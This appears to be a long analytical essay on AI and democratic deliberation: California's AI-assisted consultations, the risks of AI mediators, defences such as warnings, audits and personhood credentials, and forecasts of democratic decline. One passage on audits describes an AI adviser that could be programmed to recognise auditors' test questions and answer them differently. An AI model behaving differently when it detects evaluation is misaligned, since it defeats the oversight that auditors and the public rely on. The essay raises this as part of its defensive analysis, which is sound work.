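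In the first round of Engaged California, people affected by the Los Angeles fires described what the recovery needed, and their answers produced 19 recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). These led to an action plan for rebuilding (Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). In the second round, 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments on how to make government more efficient. The Office of Data and Innovation, which runs the programme, concluded that AI helps analyse comments like these but can mislead careless staff. One safeguard was that decision-makers could trace recommendations to individual comments (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

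The third round was about AI. More than 2,700 people took part through surveys and live discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Participants chose to join and made up about one in 15,000 Californians. They most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the recommendations will "help guide" policy, but mentions no decision they changed. These priorities are so broad that almost any AI law could seem to follow from them.

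Oregon's health commission, which used community meetings and no AI, did better because legislators had a list to approve and a budget they could increase. The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) would make Engaged California permanent and add reporting requirements. The reports would be most useful if they listed the recommendations that officials rejected.

### Who steers the mediator?

A system that writes a group's statement has more influence than a chairperson who calls on speakers. In the example with five members, suppose the AI wrongly predicts that the fifth person prefers A to B, so A now wins the simulated election. The members can still vote, but only on drafts the system has chosen. Someone who controlled the models could cause the same error on purpose, and the statement would still read like a fair compromise.

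The Habermas Machine experiments are somewhat reassuring about accidental steering. Tessler and colleagues found no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs, and after the round of criticism the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight. But they warn that such models may predict less accurately for people who don't write in standard English. Because the researchers wanted the system to be fair, their results are also weak evidence of how such a system would behave under an owner who didn't.

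Larger groups need more layers, which could let a minority decide the outcome. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then merging the tables' statements in clusters of ten. If every level followed its majority, 216 residents could decide the outcome (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). Random seating makes such an extreme result very unlikely. Publishing all 111 statements, from the tables' statements to the final one, would let residents see where their view dropped out.

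*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the philosopher Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because people should be free to argue without a machine pulling them towards agreement. Enríquez and colleagues are more comfortable with AI that finds agreement among statements people wrote than with AI that writes the agreement for them. This distinction is sensible, but software that only sorts comments can still obscure some of them. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might file them under "community impact", and nobody would notice that the neighbourhood had been left out. Weinberg would show participants how the system classified their comments and let them report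 mistakes.

### Warnings and audits

Public bodies and platforms can also use the six defences below against the harmful scenarios. None would do much against a ruler who had already used an advantage in persuasion to gain lasting power.

| Defence | Harm it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A warning before a conversation | Persuasion race, slanted assistants | Might weaken honest corrections |
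| Outside audits | Shared advisers | Privacy, if auditors read real conversations |
| Proof of personhood | Faked opinion | Anonymity |
| Disclosure rules | Faked opinion | Suspicion of honest AI users |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Faked opinion | Wrongly suspended accounts |
| In-person assemblies | Withdrawal, faked opinion | Money, and very few seats |

The evidence is best for warnings. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested one on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before an AI tried to change their minds, some participants read a few sentences saying that language models can have motives, can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by 48% (margin of error about 37% to 60%). It had no significant effect on their general trust in AI. Telling people which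 side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

The warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion, because part of the measured change would have happened anyway. The AI usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when researchers ask again. But people read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions right after it. They might soon pay little attention to a notice that appears every day.

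AI would still be persuasive even if a warning kept its full strength. Halving the 12.9 points that AI achieved in the contest with expert persuaders gives about 6.5, close to what the professional canvassers achieved. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether a warning can weaken manipulation without weakening accurate advice.

Outside audits are the main defence against slanted shared advisers. If an auditor ran the weekly test with invented voters and collected 5,000 yes-or-no recommendations each time, a shift of two percentage points would be fairly easy to distinguish from chance. At five cents per question, each test would cost only $250. A dishonest owner could try to program the adviser to recognise the auditor's questions and answer them differently, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Auditors could guard against this by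 having volunteers share their real conversations, but then strangers would read the volunteers' political questions.

Some of the legal basis for audits now exists. Newsroom America reports that California's AI policy framework includes SB 813, which concerns certifying independent organisations to verify AI systems. But a certified auditor will check for political slant only if asked. According to Weinberg, there is also no established international standard for AI tools used in public deliberation. Weinberg would bar any tool that loses minority views more often than human summarisers do.

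### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. An issuer checks someone's identity once. In the better designs, the person can then prove to a forum that they hold a valid credential without giving their name. Some deliberation platforms, including Pol.is and deliberation.io, already combine identity checks with pseudonyms, according to Enríquez and colleagues.

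Credentials would make it more expensive to fake a crowd, but people could rent theirs out. If renting one cost $20, the 800,000 fake supporters needed to swing a large national debate would cost $16 million, while the nine needed in a small planning dispute would cost $180. Credentials would therefore give the weakest protection in the local decisions where faked opinion is the most serious threat. A city could also check that commenters live there, but they would have to give up more privacy.

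If the issuer can see where people use the credential, a later government could demand a list of who joined which political forum. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as public employees who criticise their employer, may stay silent if they don't trust the promise of anonymity.

A real person can also let an AI agent do the writing. A California bill would clarify that the state's public participation laws are for humans, not automated systems that could overwhelm agencies. It was in committee in May 2026, according to BillTrack50. The principle is reasonable, but an agency can't easily tell a letter written by an AI agent from one by a resident who used AI to correct their English.

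### Labels and detection

Current disclosure rules mostly require telling people when something is artificial. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must make clear that a chatbot is an AI unless this is obvious, and users must label deepfakes. Users must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to influence a vote. The state's newer SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so it does not apply to a slanted answer about a ballot measure.

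These rules help against personas that pose as citizens, at least when the law can reach the operator. They do little about slanted assistants. Everyone in the eight-week stealth experiment knew they were using an AI but didn't know its instructions. The warning experiment suggests that people respond to being told an AI may have a motive, and a plain "AI" label doesn't include that warning. A better rule would require an assistant's owner to disclose any instruction to promote a political position. It might not protect users more than a general warning does, but journalists and rivals could check the disclosure.

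Platforms can look for fake accounts without relying on the operators' honesty, by checking which accounts share devices, post at the same moments or keep promoting the same material. But these checks also flag real people by mistake. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and its software catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 0.5% of real people. It flags 900 fakes and 4,995 real people, so about 85% of the flagged accounts belong to real people. They are likely to include campaigners who coordinate openly, such as tenants who all post before a council vote. Human review or a quick appeal would reduce the harm, but both take staff.

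### Meeting in person

In-person assemblies avoid much of this, because bots can't attend and organisers choose the members by lottery. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar forums worldwide, and cites research suggesting that they can reduce polarisation and build trust. *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (King, 2026) describes a Brussels assembly in which a few dozen randomly chosen people spent an April weekend in the regional parliament working on proposals to improve waste management. One was a high-school student who had never done anything like it. King reports a mixture of enthusiasm and disappointment with the city's experiment.

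If each of the 1,000 forums had 50 to 200 members, they would have involved at most 200,000 people. Assemblies can therefore protect particular decisions but can't replace public argument. Their members can also ask the same AI assistant about the subject outside the sessions, so an assembly needs its own experts and briefing papers.

Chwalisz and colleagues worry that AI could spoil what makes deliberative meetings valuable, including the practice they give people. They favour using AI for translation, or for prompts that help people examine their own reasons. They are wary of software that turns a transcript into themes and presents them to participants as "what you said". Practitioners compare this to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

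### Institutions and resilience

Most of these defences depend more on competent institutions than on better AI. Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that public bodies lack the staff to buy them wisely, the power to audit them and the rules to govern them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view of AI in general. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

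Faked opinion fits this view well, because an agency could already check for it by writing to a sample of commenters by post. But slow institutions also delay the defences, and some of the organisations doing the persuading move quickly. American political consultants have taken up AI faster than many agencies can change a consultation rule. If organisations set the pace, deliberation is in most danger where campaigns adapt faster than the public bodies they want to influence.

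### Which countries are most exposed?

A pilot index scores 27 countries on their exposure to democratic backsliding (a decline in elections, liberties or checks on power) that AI could worsen. It combines 29 indicators on AI with 88 on the general health of democracy, grouped under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. A higher score means less exposure. Denmark scored highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies.

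That ranking partly results from the choice of indicators. Three-quarters of them measure democracy rather than AI, and the researchers included these so that authoritarian states would lose more points for the same level of AI capability. Polarisation was the lowest of the five scores for every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking, which suggests that it is where established democracies are most vulnerable. But the polarisation indicators were also the least consistent with one another, so the score may not measure a single thing.

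The rankings also depend on how scores are averaged. A country that scores 80 under four headings and 30 under the fifth has an ordinary average of 70, ahead of a country that scores 68 under all five. A geometric average, which a single low score pulls down further, puts it behind, at about 66. With real data, switching to a geometric average moves New Zealand from 10th to 19th. The index also skips any indicator for which a country has no data, which could raise the scores of governments that publish little.

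The researchers call the index an early version and invite criticism. It is of limited use for assessing deliberation because only one heading deals directly with propaganda and synthetic content, and a country can offset a bad score there with a good one on inequality. A fair test would compare countries that are equally democratic today but differ on the 29 AI indicators, and check whether democracy had declined more in the more exposed countries by the mid-2030s.

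## What odds do forecasters give, and how good is their record?

Unlike the European foresight teams, forecasters already give odds on how democracies will fare, although nobody can compare countries exposed to AI persuasion with less exposed ones until the mid-2030s. The forecast closest to this subject gives about a one-in-four chance of severe democratic decline among the largest economies if AI progress is rapid, but it doesn't cover persuasion or deliberation. Forecasters also have a mixed record on political questions that run for decades.

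### One in four, if AI progress is rapid

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Those ten are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy, Canada, China and Russia, and the last two are already authoritarian.

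Without assuming anything about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay at about two. The experts also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would turn authoritarian, bringing the number to at least four, and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more.

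Experts who expected higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly by adding less democratic ones.

"About two" is a central estimate, while 25% is the chance of an unusual outcome, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They don't show that experts see almost no danger without rapid AI progress. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and that the chance of four or more authoritarian states is 25% with it and 5% without it. That expert's overall chance of four or more is 10%, and their best guess is still two.

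### What the index measures

The panel used the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister company of *The Economist*. The EIU scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture, then averages the five scores. It classes countries above 6 as democracies, those between 4 and 6 as hybrid regimes, and those at 4 or below as authoritarian.

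Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts without betting. As of August 2025, 94 forecasters there expected the United States to score 7.37 on the Economist Democracy Index for 2026 (*What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States*, 2025). The country would have to lose more than three points from there to count as authoritarian, and it could stop being a democracy long before its score fell that far.

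Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* covers the smaller fall, resolving as yes if the EIU calls the country hybrid or authoritarian in any index report published before 1 January 2030. In October 2025 the odds were 18%. Manifold's users bet play money, and a bet that pays out in 2030 ties that money up for years, so Manifold's long-range odds deserve less trust than its short-range ones.

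None of these forecasts measures deliberation or persuasion. If most voters took their view of a pension bill from two AI assistants that both got it wrong, elections would still be free and the score might not change. A government that jailed its critics would lower the score without changing anyone's mind. The experts' reasons were mostly about force and control, so their 25% is evidence about lasting power, the gravest of the five routes to damage, but offers very little evidence about the other four.

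Forecasters could base questions about deliberation on data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. V-Dem scores whether governments justify their decisions with public reasons, consult widely and respect counterarguments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberation worsened in 26 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. In the 1990s it had worsened in nine and improved in 41.

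A country counts as worse in this comparison if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.05 lower than ten years earlier and the margins of error don't overlap. Forecasters could estimate how many countries will meet that test in 2035, but the count wouldn't show how much of the decline came from AI persuasion. Governments were evidently able to damage deliberation before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

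### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus has several long-range questions about democracy. Most have only a few dozen forecasters, and some of the figures below date from early 2025, before much of what has since happened in American politics:

- **American score in 2040:** in Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020), the median of 54 forecasters was 7.2 in February 2025, with a 6.8% chance of a score below 5.
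- **A fall below 7:** in Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index by 2040?*, 33 forecasters gave this a 30% chance in January 2025.
- **Unbroken liberal democracy:** in Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy until 2030, 2040, and 2050?*, 66 forecasters gave chances of 82.4%, 73% and 60% for the three dates in January 2025.
- **Democracy worldwide:** in Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy in 2040?* (2021), 29 forecasters gave an estimate of 52.5% in October 2025.

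The first two forecasts are inconsistent. The forecasters who gave a median forecast of 7.2 for 2040 also gave a 25% chance of a score below about 6.4, which implies a chance of a little over 40% that the score will be below 7 that year. A fall below 7 at any time up to 2040 must be at least as likely, yet the other group gave it only a 30% chance. Donald Trump returned to office in the month between the forecasts, which may explain part of the gap. Small groups answering separate questions can also easily contradict one another, and nobody has to reconcile their answers.

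The estimate for the whole world depends heavily on which countries count as democracies. By V-Dem's count, 26% of people live in a democracy now, so a forecast of 52.5% by 2040 means the share would double. But V-Dem has classed India as an autocracy since 2017, while the EIU still counts it as a democracy. Adding India's nearly 1.5 billion people brings the present share to about 44%, so the same forecast implies only a modest increase.

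The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* uses more precise questions. It is the average probability that forecasters give to 39 possible events. Metaculus runs it with Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly surveys political scientists about American democracy. One question is whether the Justice Department will announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent of the president. The opponent must be a current or former president or vice president, a top congressional leader, or a manager of an earlier impeachment of the sitting president. In August 2026, forecasters gave this a 45% chance of happening by the end of the year and a 53% chance of happening in 2027–2028, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

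The question that comes closest to deliberation is probably whether at least three competitive races for governor or the Senate will go without a general-election debate. Metaculus forecasters gave that an 18% chance for 2025–2026, while estimates from three AI forecasting systems ranged from 34% to 53%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the average for 2027–2028 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%. The post also notes that somebody had to choose the questions, and that the parties may threaten democracy in different ways. A list that covers the ways one party threatens democracy more thoroughly will make that party look worse, even if the forecasts are accurate.

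Whether a forecast comes true can depend on its exact wording. The AI panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

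### Starting from base rates

Forecasters often start with how often something has happened in similar cases (the base rate) and then adjust it for what is different this time, but it is difficult to choose which cases to use.

Democracy Without Borders reports that Angola was the only one of the 167 countries in the EIU's 2025 index that became authoritarian. If each of the eight large democracies had a one-in-167 chance of turning authoritarian every year from 2026 to 2040, and none recovered, the chance that at least two would do so is about 15%. One case in one year is very weak evidence for that rate, and Japan has little in common with Angola. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes full democracies as "extremely stable", which is a reason for a lower estimate, at least for the countries in that category.

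V-Dem's data suggest the opposite. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of them (54%). The list includes four of the eight large democracies: the United States, Britain, Italy and India, which V-Dem already counts as an autocracy. If each of the other three had an independent 54% chance of breaking down, the chance of at least two doing so would be about 56%.

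These calculations give 15% and 56% for what sounds like the same event. They differ partly because V-Dem can count a democracy as having broken down while it is still well above the EIU's threshold for authoritarian states. The rest of the difference arises because one calculation compares Britain with all the world's countries, and the other only with countries already in decline.

The 54% also covers only countries still in decline, so it isn't the chance that a declining democracy breaks down. Eight of the 13 countries that are still democracies joined the list in the past two years, so they have had little time to break down. Countries leave the list when they recover, as South Korea did after defeating its president's attempt to impose martial law, or when their autocracies stabilize, as in Russia and Turkey. The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy*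 covers the previous year's edition, in which the equivalent figure was 67%. That 13-point change in one year makes the base rate too unstable to support a precise forecast for 2040.

Democracy looks rare over the whole of recorded history but fairly normal over the past 50 years, so going further back doesn't settle the matter. *Is Democracy a Fad?* points out that no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted democracy's recent rise.

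Before considering AI, a reasonable forecaster could therefore start with a probability almost anywhere between a few per cent and 50%. The experts' 25% is well within that range, so base rates don't count against it or strongly support it.

### Why the gap between two conditions isn't an effect

Experts expect more authoritarian states if AI progress is rapid. Rapid progress and democratic decline could share a cause, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily save any democracies.

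Rivalry between great powers might cause both rapid AI progress and democratic decline, since it could lead governments to spend heavily on AI and to silence critics at home. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI has no effect on democracy and there is a 50% chance of intense rivalry. With intense rivalry, the chance of rapid AI progress is 75% and the chance of severe democratic decline is 30%. Without it, those chances are 25% and 10%. Because rapid progress is evidence of rivalry, the chance of severe decline is 25% if progress is rapid (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%) and 15% if it isn't.

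The Forecasting Research Institute describes its scenarios only as a way to "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. Estimating the effect of rapid progress would require a different question, such as how the forecast would change if a treaty slowed AI while everything else stayed the same. Experts could answer that, but nobody could score their answers properly, because AI will either be slowed by a treaty or not, and we can't observe both outcomes.

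The same problem affects forecasts about elections. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists how they would rate American democracy in 2032, on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on who wins the presidency in 2028. The average was 72 for a Democrat, 67 for a Republican without Trump's endorsement and 49 for a Republican with it. Some of the 23-point gap between the Democrat and Trump's candidate presumably reflects what the winner would do. But Trump's candidate might also be more likely to win if the courts and the press had already weakened by 2028, in which case the rating would be low whoever won.

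Forecasters also sometimes ignore the condition in a conditional question. Bright Line Watch asked people and AI systems to assume that an event had happened and estimate what would follow. One of the AI systems, FutureSearch, gave a written explanation that explicitly didn't make that assumption. Bright Line Watch suspects that some of the human experts didn't make it either, but it hadn't asked them for explanations.

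### Breaking a scenario into steps

Another way to estimate the chance of a scenario is to list what must happen and multiply. Take the scenario of faked public opinion. AI agents must pass as people, platforms must fail to notice them, readers must follow the false majority, the operator must be able to keep paying, and officials must act on what they see. If each step has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is:

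0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%

The 70% is invented, and the steps are unlikely to be independent, because better AI would help the agents both pass as people and avoid detection. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions favour the operator, and that each step has a 90% chance if they do and a 50% chance if they don't. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is nearly double what it would be if the steps were independent.

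| How the steps are linked | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| A shared cause, as in this example | 31% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 70% |

Links between the steps can also make the scenario less likely. An operator who fools many readers attracts attention and is more likely to be noticed. If success at some steps makes failure at others likely enough, the chance of all five succeeding can fall to zero. So if we know only that each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

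Bright Line Watch used a short version of this method. After an adjustment for past pessimism, its political scientists gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the 2026 midterms. They gave a 27% chance that, in the first such case, the rightful winner would not be in office by the end of January 2027. Multiplying the two gives about a 4% chance of both. The equivalent figure for the investigation of a high-profile opponent was 39%, because the experts thought charges would probably follow once the department announced a case. Separating the attempt from its success shows where a safeguard would help. Courts and election officials already make a stolen governorship unlikely, but very little seems to prevent an announced investigation from leading to a charge.

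Multiplying probabilities can also make a scenario look too unlikely. If someone divides the same scenario into ten steps and gives each a 70% chance, the result is less than 3%. Later steps should usually get higher probabilities, because they assume the operator has succeeded at all the earlier ones. And if there are five independent scenarios with a 17% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is about 60%.

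### Why a good story seems likely

People are bad at estimating the chance that several events will all happen when the events form a story. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen, but the forecasters' average estimate for the second was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%).

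The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people tend to judge a series of events by how well the events fit together. A good scenario writer works hard to make them fit. The story of a chief executive who secretly takes over the government, for example, has dates, motives and a plausible next move at every stage. These details make the story easier to believe but less likely to happen as written.

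Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political forecasting since the 1980s, found a related error in experiments described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to imagine in detail the different ways the futures of countries such as Canada might unfold. As they did, they raised the probabilities of so many possibilities that the total came to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who generally made the best forecasts, were the most affected, apparently because they could easily see how almost anything could happen.

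Anyone who reads a long account of how AI persuasion could damage democracy can make the same error. Readers can guard against it by estimating the probability of the general outcome before reading the scenarios, then dividing that estimate among them. It also helps to include "none of these" and make the probabilities add up to 100%. The foresight teams avoid false precision by leaving out probabilities, but this gives readers no such check, and they may well assume that one of the four detailed futures in a report will happen.

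### How well do forecasts last for decades?

Tetlock and three colleagues published one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting in 2023. They checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders as subjects because both develop slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat experts from other fields at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists did no better than anyone else at predicting border changes, and those forecasts lost accuracy faster than the nuclear ones as they reached further ahead. Some long-range political forecasting is therefore possible, but expertise doesn't reliably improve it.

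Even the good result is fragile, because scores for rare events depend heavily on one or two cases. The researchers rescored the forecasts as though history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

The study gives only moderate reason to trust forecasts for 2040. Most borders don't move in any given decade, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little change. The AI panel asked about a period of major change, in which a technology has just matched or surpassed the best humans at almost everything. Nobody has a record of forecasting politics under those conditions.

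### Recent forecasts about democracy

Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. At the end of 2024, forecasters in Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world* expected a 2025 figure of 1.09 billion, and gave a 50% chance that it would fall between 978 million and 1.27 billion. V-Dem counted about 600 million. More than half of the shortfall arose because V-Dem stopped classifying the United States, which has 343 million people, as a liberal democracy.

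That decision also affects how to judge the 82.4% chance forecasters gave the United States of remaining a liberal democracy until 2030. By V-Dem's measure, the country had lost that status within a year. One miss doesn't discredit forecasters who had allowed for an 18% risk. The population forecast looks worse, because its range seems to have been too narrow to allow for one large country changing category.

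The American threat index has done better so far. By August 2026, 11 of the events it tracks for 2025–2026 had occurred, four of them before the index opened. The five events that forecasters rated most likely all occurred, as did two they had put at 13% and 7%. The index can't be fully scored until 31 December, because most questions can't resolve as no before then.

In both surprises, the forecasters had overlooked something that had already happened. A former vice admiral had filed in January to run for Congress, less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the published criteria. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, found the filing and put the chance at 99% or more, while the people on Metaculus stayed at 7%. The same systems were overconfident on some questions. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state had repealed a law protecting people from abusive lawsuits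 over their speech, based on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient to settle the question.

Bright Line Watch found in its past surveys that political scientists overestimate how often bad events will happen, and it now lowers their forecasts to correct for this. The AI panel's experts come from a different field and answered a different question, so the same correction may not apply to their 25% figure. Still, the political scientists' record is a reason to think 25% is more likely too high than too low, while the Metaculus error on liberal democracies is a reason not to lower it much.

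### The elections that AI was supposed to upend

The warnings before 2024 were dramatic. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects several, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

Although nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted upheaval from AI didn't happen. They found that other things mattered much more, such as politicians' willingness to lie and break norms. They argue that the warnings didn't account for what researchers already knew about persuasion. Most people have settled loyalties, attention is scarce, and campaigns that spend enormous sums still change few votes. In one experiment,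 researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election and found no effect on turnout, feelings about the candidates or political knowledge.

Simon and Altay deserve credit as forecasters here because they and a colleague published their sceptical view in 2023, before most of the votes. The warnings are harder to score. "Armageddon" has no resolution criteria, and people can be extremely concerned about something without thinking it likely. Someone who gave disaster a 10% chance could have been right about the odds and right to worry.

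The 2024 result is also weaker evidence about the 2030s than it may seem, because it came before AI beat expert persuaders in conversation and when few campaigns were using chatbots to talk to voters. Simon and Altay's point about the limits on reach should hold up well, but their point about the weak record of advertisements is less relevant to conversations.

Experts remained almost as worried about AI-made disinformation after 2024 as before. *Expert Foresight on AI-Driven Disinformation*, published in December 2025, reports that it had less impact than people had anticipated, but that experts still predicted a substantial rise in the short term. Both can be true because the amount of disinformation can grow a great deal without changing how many people believe it.

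The predicted rise has largely happened. In 2026 state-backed operators used AI agents to run influence campaigns, and dozens of American political campaigns used chatbots to text voters. But the agents' work was crude, few voters replied to the chatbots, and there is still no good evidence of an upheaval.

This evidence is much better at ruling out large effects than small ones. If AI had moved millions of votes in the midterms, pollsters and campaigns would probably have noticed results they couldn't explain, but a shift of half a point in a close race would look like ordinary variation.

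Forecasters could make their next predictions easier to judge by specifying in advance what evidence would count. For 2028, they could estimate the chance that a randomised trial in a real election finds that an AI campaign raised support for its candidate by at least one percentage point. The trial would need to measure support among everyone the campaign tried to contact, including people who didn't reply. If several such trials found no effect, sceptics would have much stronger evidence than they got from 2024.
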